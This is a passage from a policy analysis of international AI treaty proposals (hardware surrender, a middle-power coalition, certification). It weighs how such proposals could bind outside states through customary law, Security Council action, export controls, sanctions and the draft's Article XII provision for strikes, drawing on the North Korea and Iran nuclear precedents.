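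Finke's agreement caps the computing power used for training but does not forbid building data centres. A party could therefore build one during the four-month notice period and start a huge training run on the day it left, when the other parties might have just begun to respond.

The surrender rule discourages leaving, but it can also discourage joining. Suppose a state owns chips and factories worth 10 to it and would gain 2 by joining and staying. If it joins and later leaves, it loses the 10, which it would have kept as an outsider. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if the state puts its chance of leaving below one in six. A country with no chips has nothing to surrender, but a cautious government with a large chip industry might well put the chance higher, so the rule is the greatest deterrent to the states whose membership matters most.

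It may also be impossible to enforce against the United States and China, the two most powerful parties, because each would help decide, as a council member, where its own hardware went. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they list stronger safeguards that the parties could add. Chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission, or the United States and China could fit switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres. The parties could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Each of these safeguards would make a promise to stay more believable, but would let a rival shut down part of the economy.

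### A coalition without the superpowers

Under another proposal, middle powers would form a coalition to press all other countries, including the superpowers, to accept inspections and limits like those in the institute's draft. Middle powers are countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make the superpowers stop on their own. Without an agreement, such a country may have to side with the United States or China and hope that the winner respects its independence. It would also have no control over whether the winner's AI was safe.

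The agreement would activate once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, members would not have to impose penalties, so early members would not have to face a superpower's retaliation alone. After activation, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If a country carried out more dangerous research outside the inspection system, the penalties would rise in steps, from stronger export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. All members would act together so that any retaliation would fall on all of them. In extreme cases, they could also claim a right of self-defence.

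The population condition is hard for rich countries to meet. The EU has about 18 per cent of world output but less than 6 per cent of the world's people. Adding Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia raises the share of output to about 30 per cent but leaves the share of people below 10 per cent. The EU and India together would just pass both thresholds. Without India, the rich countries would need several others as large as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

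Neither threshold requires a coalition to include the suppliers whose loss would hurt an AI developer most. A coalition could meet both without the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea, and it would then have little to withhold from the American or Chinese chip industry. Requiring a short list of suppliers to join would give the first members more power than adding another few per cent of world output, though each listed supplier could then delay the agreement by staying out.

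A coalition that only just reached 20 per cent would also face an economy four times its size. If an embargo cost both sides the same amount in total, members would lose four times as much relative to their income. The plan relies on the coalition growing to correct this, because each new member makes joining more attractive and staying out more expensive. Eventually, one superpower might join to weaken the other, which would then have to join too. This could happen, and something similar happened with ozone, but the United States pushed for a treaty from the start in that case.

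Critics argue that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance of decisive power if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The plan's proponents agree that this criticism is reasonable and say it is why they included measures beyond trade. They hope that economic pressure would at least slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers prepared a stronger response. Given how quickly AI has advanced in 2026, a coalition that still has to negotiate, ratify and grow would probably arrive late.

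### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a certification scheme for civilian AI. A new international organisation would certify countries that regulated their AI companies to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips and other inputs. Enforcing these restrictions could be a condition of certification.

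The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and the campaign against money laundering, where countries already judge one another's regulators. In January 2014, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that India's safety oversight fell short of international standards. Indian airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The penalty worked quickly because India wanted the flights, could fix the problem cheaply and had no strategic reason to keep weak rules.

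Certification is less harsh on outsiders than the other two plans because a country that meets the standard keeps its trade. This also makes certification easier to defend under the WTO's shrimp ruling. National regulators handle daily supervision, so foreign inspectors need not enter every company.

The import ban would be hard to apply, however. Companies use AI to write software, design products and answer customers, and customs officers can't tell from a finished car which model helped design it. The ozone treaty's parties gave up their ban on goods made with CFCs for the same reason. Customs officers could turn away everything from an uncertified country, but that would be a general embargo, which few governments would impose because another country's regulator is weak. The ban would work best on AI services, since a buyer usually knows who supplies them.

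The scheme also leaves out military AI. A government could regulate its companies well and keep its certificate while secretly pursuing superintelligence for its army. Certification could therefore help spread ordinary safety rules, but it could not by itself stop a state from racing to build superintelligence.

| | Scher and colleagues | Middle-power coalition | Certification scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
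| Who starts | The United States and China | States with 20% of world output and 20% of its people | Any group of states with large markets |
| What joining brings | New chips and monitored use of them | Trade with members and a share in joint protection | Access to certified countries' markets and chips |
| What staying out costs | Supplies of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | AI trade at first, then possibly all trade with members | Sales of goods and services that rely on AI |
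| Where it breaks | Either power refuses, or others reject a council of two | A superpower picks off members or ignores the penalties | Nobody can trace AI in goods, or a state races through its army |

### Pressure on small members

The middle-power coalition would be the most exposed to threats against individual members. Its members plan to share the cost of retaliation, but the United States could offer each of them a separate deal. Suppose retaliation costs the coalition 100 in total and membership is worth 12 to each of ten members. Each bears 10, so they all stay. If one accepts a private offer to leave, the other nine bear about 11 each and still stay. If a second leaves, the remaining eight bear 12.5 each and would all be better off outside, so the United States would need to win over only two members to break up the coalition.

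The plan concedes that its first version did not deal with this. It suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. It also argues that pressure would fail against leaders who truly believed that the best they could expect from superintelligence was their country losing its independence.

The penalties might hold existing members, but they would make governments more hesitant to join, as would the surrender of hardware in the institute's draft. The argument from belief is stronger, though it depends on governments keeping their conviction through elections and even when a car industry is at risk. The October 2025 vote on shipping emissions is discouraging because support for the rules shrank after the American threats.

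## Binding states that refuse to join

Some capable states may stay outside a treaty whatever the parties offer them or refuse to sell them. A treaty does not bind a state that has not accepted it, so to restrain that state the parties could rely on a rule that binds all states, cut off supplies its programme needs, or punish it until it stops. Governments have tried all three, mostly to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

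### Customary law

A treaty rule binds states that haven't joined the treaty once it becomes customary law. The UN International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* explains that this requires states to both follow the practice and accept it as law. If most states avoid something only because it is expensive or useless to them, no customary rule forms.

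It is hard to prove that a treaty rule has become custom and so binds a state outside the treaty. A 1958 convention provided that neighbouring states should normally divide the seabed along a line equally distant from both coasts. West Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, and the line would have given it a small share of the North Sea because its coast curves inwards. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had become custom. In 1969 the International Court of Justice disagreed. It accepted that custom can form quickly, but only if practice is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and includes the states the rule affects most.

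Whether a ban on AI research became customary law would presumably depend on the practice of the states able to train leading models, all of which are still training them. Even if the United States and China stopped, and most states came to treat the halt as law, a state that wanted to continue could exempt itself from the rule as a "persistent objector". It would have to object clearly while the rule was forming, make its objection known to other states and keep objecting. A government that had just refused to join a treaty on the same subject could do this easily. Most lawyers think that no state can opt out of peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but a ban on AI research is very unlikely to reach that status in time.

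Custom works better when few states want to do what it forbids. The customary ban on using chemical weapons binds Egypt and Israel, for example, although neither is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is much less clear that custom forbids them to own such weapons.

### Laws made by the Security Council

The UN Security Council can act much faster. When it finds a threat to peace, it can order measures that all UN members must carry out. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

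The UN Security Council usually directs binding orders at one state or conflict, but Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, applies to every state. That February, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The resolution requires states to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the materials for making them and to control exports. It immediately bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

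Pakistan, then a Council member, objected to the Council writing laws for the world but joined the unanimous vote in favour. Unanimity was probably possible only because the resolution did not restrict governments' own weapons. It also left each government to write its own laws, and the committee that reviews them cannot punish a state that does little.

A similar resolution on AI could order every state to stop companies on its territory from training models above a set limit. This would keep foreign laboratories from avoiding the limit by working in countries whose parliaments have not approved a treaty. But Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution, and any permanent member would surely veto a ban on its own government's programme. The countries most likely to face such a resolution are therefore those that have neither a veto nor an ally with one.

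Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity so that researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence could be prosecuted. However, the International Criminal Court can normally try only citizens of its member states or people who commit crimes on a member's territory. If a country stayed outside the agreement, the court could try its researchers for work done at home only if the country belonged to the court or the Security Council referred the case.

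### Reaching foreign factories

A country that supplies essential technology can restrict foreign companies without a UN vote. Under the American foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad count as American exports because their makers used American technology, software or machines. The maker then needs an American licence to sell them to certain customers.

The Chinese company Huawei, for example, designed its own phone processors and paid TSMC to make them in Taiwan. The chips never passed through the United States, but TSMC made them with American equipment. In May 2020 the United States extended its export controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with such equipment. TSMC now needed an American licence to deliver them. If it had ignored the controls, it could have lost access to machines and software it could not replace. It stopped taking Huawei's orders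 and ended deliveries that September. In October 2022 the United States used the same method to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

American export controls can bind states outside an agreement only while the American technology is hard to replace. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. The controls have also given China a strong reason to develop its own equipment. Allies may resist too. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

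In an AI treaty, a rule like this could stop companies in outside states from selling each other chips, as long as those companies relied on the parties' machines. It would not affect the chips an outsider already had or the research it did with them.

### North Korea since it left

North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, less than four years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council responded with sanctions five days later and tightened them after each further test.

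| Nuclear test | Main sanctions that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2006 | Bans on trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxuries |
| May 2009 | Ban on all arms exports |
| February 2013 | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers |
| January 2016 | Inspection of all cargo, limits on coal and iron exports |
| September 2016 | Cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | Ban on textile exports, cap on oil imports |

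The early sanctions were narrow, and China, by far North Korea's largest trading partner, did not enforce them strictly. The later ones were severe, and North Korea's exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. But by then it had tested a very powerful bomb and long-range missiles.

Enforcement has since weakened. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions on North Korea in 2022. In 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported violations. North Korea also raises money by theft, and the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. That year SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

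A government considering leaving a treaty could find encouragement in North Korea's example. North Korea kept its weapons and has not been invaded, whereas Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, fell in 2011 to rebels with NATO air support. But North Korea's choice has also brought it two decades of poverty and isolation, and no other state has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

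Sanctions would have to work much faster against an AI programme. The Council took eleven years to reach its harshest measures against North Korea, even though each nuclear test gave it clear proof of what the country was doing. A state with large data centres might need only a year or two to catch up with parties that had stopped, and could do so without any visible test.

### The strikes on Iran

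Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later.

Iran then had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The European Union sees no credible civilian reason for it (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*, 2026). But the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said at the time that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

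The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about the programme. In September, The Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted Grossi as saying that his agency had lost track of the enriched uranium at the attacked sites more than a year earlier.

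In September 2025, earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran came back into force, including an order to stop enriching uranium. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in 2026, and the IAEA's board discussed the strikes at a special session on 2 March (IAEA, 2026). The attackers also assassinated senior Iranian leaders, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, under whom Iran had officially forbidden nuclear weapons.

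Iran blames the attacks for the breakdown in inspections. Its ambassador, Najafi, had already made this argument before the second round of attacks, in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025). France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in September that no country may suspend its inspection agreement and that inspectors could return safely (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). They proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council.

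By November Iran was admitting inspectors only to its Bushehr power plant. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), a reprinted Al Jazeera article, quotes the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian, who said Iran did this because it feared that whatever inspectors learned at the sensitive sites would reach the United States and Israel and help them plan further attacks. Coe and Vaynman described this problem, and the strikes have made it worse.

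Iran's foreign ministry says the country remains committed to the treaty. But on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). On 23 November the Russian magazine Profile (2026) reported that withdrawal bills were before parliament. The Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported in September that Russia and China do not support an exit. Iran can hardly do without their help, so it may gain more by threatening to leave than by leaving.

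*Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, presents the calls for withdrawal as a loss of confidence in a system that did not protect Iran's nuclear sites. Membership did not protect them, but Iran was in breach of its obligations and had a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, while most members have no nuclear sites that another state would want to attack. The cases of Iran and North Korea suggest that a state is in most danger when it is close to a bomb but does not yet have one. A government in that position may decide to finish the bomb quickly and in secret, while one far from a bomb has good reason not to seek one.

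### Article XII of the draft AI treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow similar attacks on AI programmes. If there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to try, Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against them, whether or not their country has joined. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

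Force is meant as a last resort. Except in emergencies, parties must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. An attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical. The attacker may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. It must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate. A state that leaves the treaty remains a possible target.

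A single party can decide that the evidence is good enough and attack without asking the others. The treaty's Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. An earlier version of the article, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the parties. This at least gave smaller members a chance to object, but the later draft omits it.

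### Would such an attack be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on the self-defence exception, arguing that superintelligence would develop so quickly, and do so much harm, that states might have to act before an attack occurs.

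Many governments accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to begin. But training an AI model is not an armed attack, even if it could end in disaster for other countries, and the state training it may intend no harm. Article XII therefore needs a much broader idea of self-defence than most governments accept.

The Security Council rejected a similar argument in 1981. Israel had bombed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to prevent Iraq from building a bomb. The Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter, and even the United States voted in favour.

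The parties to an AI treaty could not remove this obstacle by agreeing among themselves, because a UN member's duties under the Charter override its duties under other treaties. Their promise not to retaliate would not bind an outsider, which could lawfully defend itself and ask its allies for help. A state also cannot violate a treaty it has not joined, although the draft refers to outsiders acting "in violation of" its articles.

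Article XII has a better legal basis against parties than against non-parties, because a state can consent to foreign action on its territory. Members of the African Union, for instance, have accepted that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But the Union's assembly must first decide to intervene, whereas Article XII lets one party act alone.

This consent probably would not outlast a party's withdrawal. Scher and colleagues cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former party. But North Korea was still a UN member, so the Security Council could impose sanctions on it whether or not it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council also acted under a part of the UN Charter that covers only measures short of force. The precedent therefore supports sanctions on a former party but not an air strike by one state.

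Their other precedents include the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. These cases show that powerful states attack weapons programmes, but they don't show that other states accept such attacks as lawful.

### Would the warning deter anyone?

Scher and colleagues admit that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it openly because a government that wrongly expects to benefit from superintelligence will not be deterred by the danger itself and needs to know that others will stop it. They also argue that a written article can limit when and how states use force, whereas without a treaty, states that felt threatened might attack anyway.

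The earlier race example shows roughly how believable the threat must be. A state racing alone with a 95 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe could expect 1.148, compared with 1 from joining. If a strike that ended its programme would leave it with 0.4, a 20 per cent chance of such a strike would be just enough to make joining the better choice. Governments that are more confident of avoiding catastrophe are harder to deter. If the state put that risk at only 5 per cent, the chance of a strike would have to be about 38 per cent.

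Nuclear powers may be even harder to bind. Suppose the parties think an outsider's programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while bombing it has a 15 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will not attack, and the outsider can work this out. They might attack if they thought the catastrophe would be human extinction, and much worse than a nuclear war that some people would survive, but the threat would deter the outsider only if it believed them. The threat would be most credible against states without nuclear weapons, which would give those states a reason to acquire some or find a nuclear-armed ally.

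*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will sabotage rivals' AI projects even without a treaty. They could begin with spying, then have insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. In dire circumstances, they might turn to wider hostilities or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Data centres above ground are vulnerable because nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would bring a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

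Quiet sabotage is less likely to cause escalation than the open attacks in Article XII. A government whose training run fails for no clear reason can avoid a public confrontation, but it will be under great pressure to strike back if another country announces that it has bombed a data centre. The public statement that Article XII requires makes the power to attack harder to abuse, but it also makes escalation more likely.

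An attack might not end the programme either. Bombs can destroy chips and buildings, but researchers could continue elsewhere with a copy of the model on a portable drive. After the strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of uranium they had previously measured. Parties that bombed a data centre could similarly lose track of the surviving chips and models.

Scher and colleagues count freedom from attack among the benefits of joining, since a party can make and own AI chips under inspection without provoking the others. Iran's experience makes this harder to believe. The draft allows inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the United States and China, the two countries best able to carry out an attack, would see all the inspection results. A hesitant government would want a firm promise that nobody would bomb a site inspectors had cleared, but Article XII does not contain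 one.
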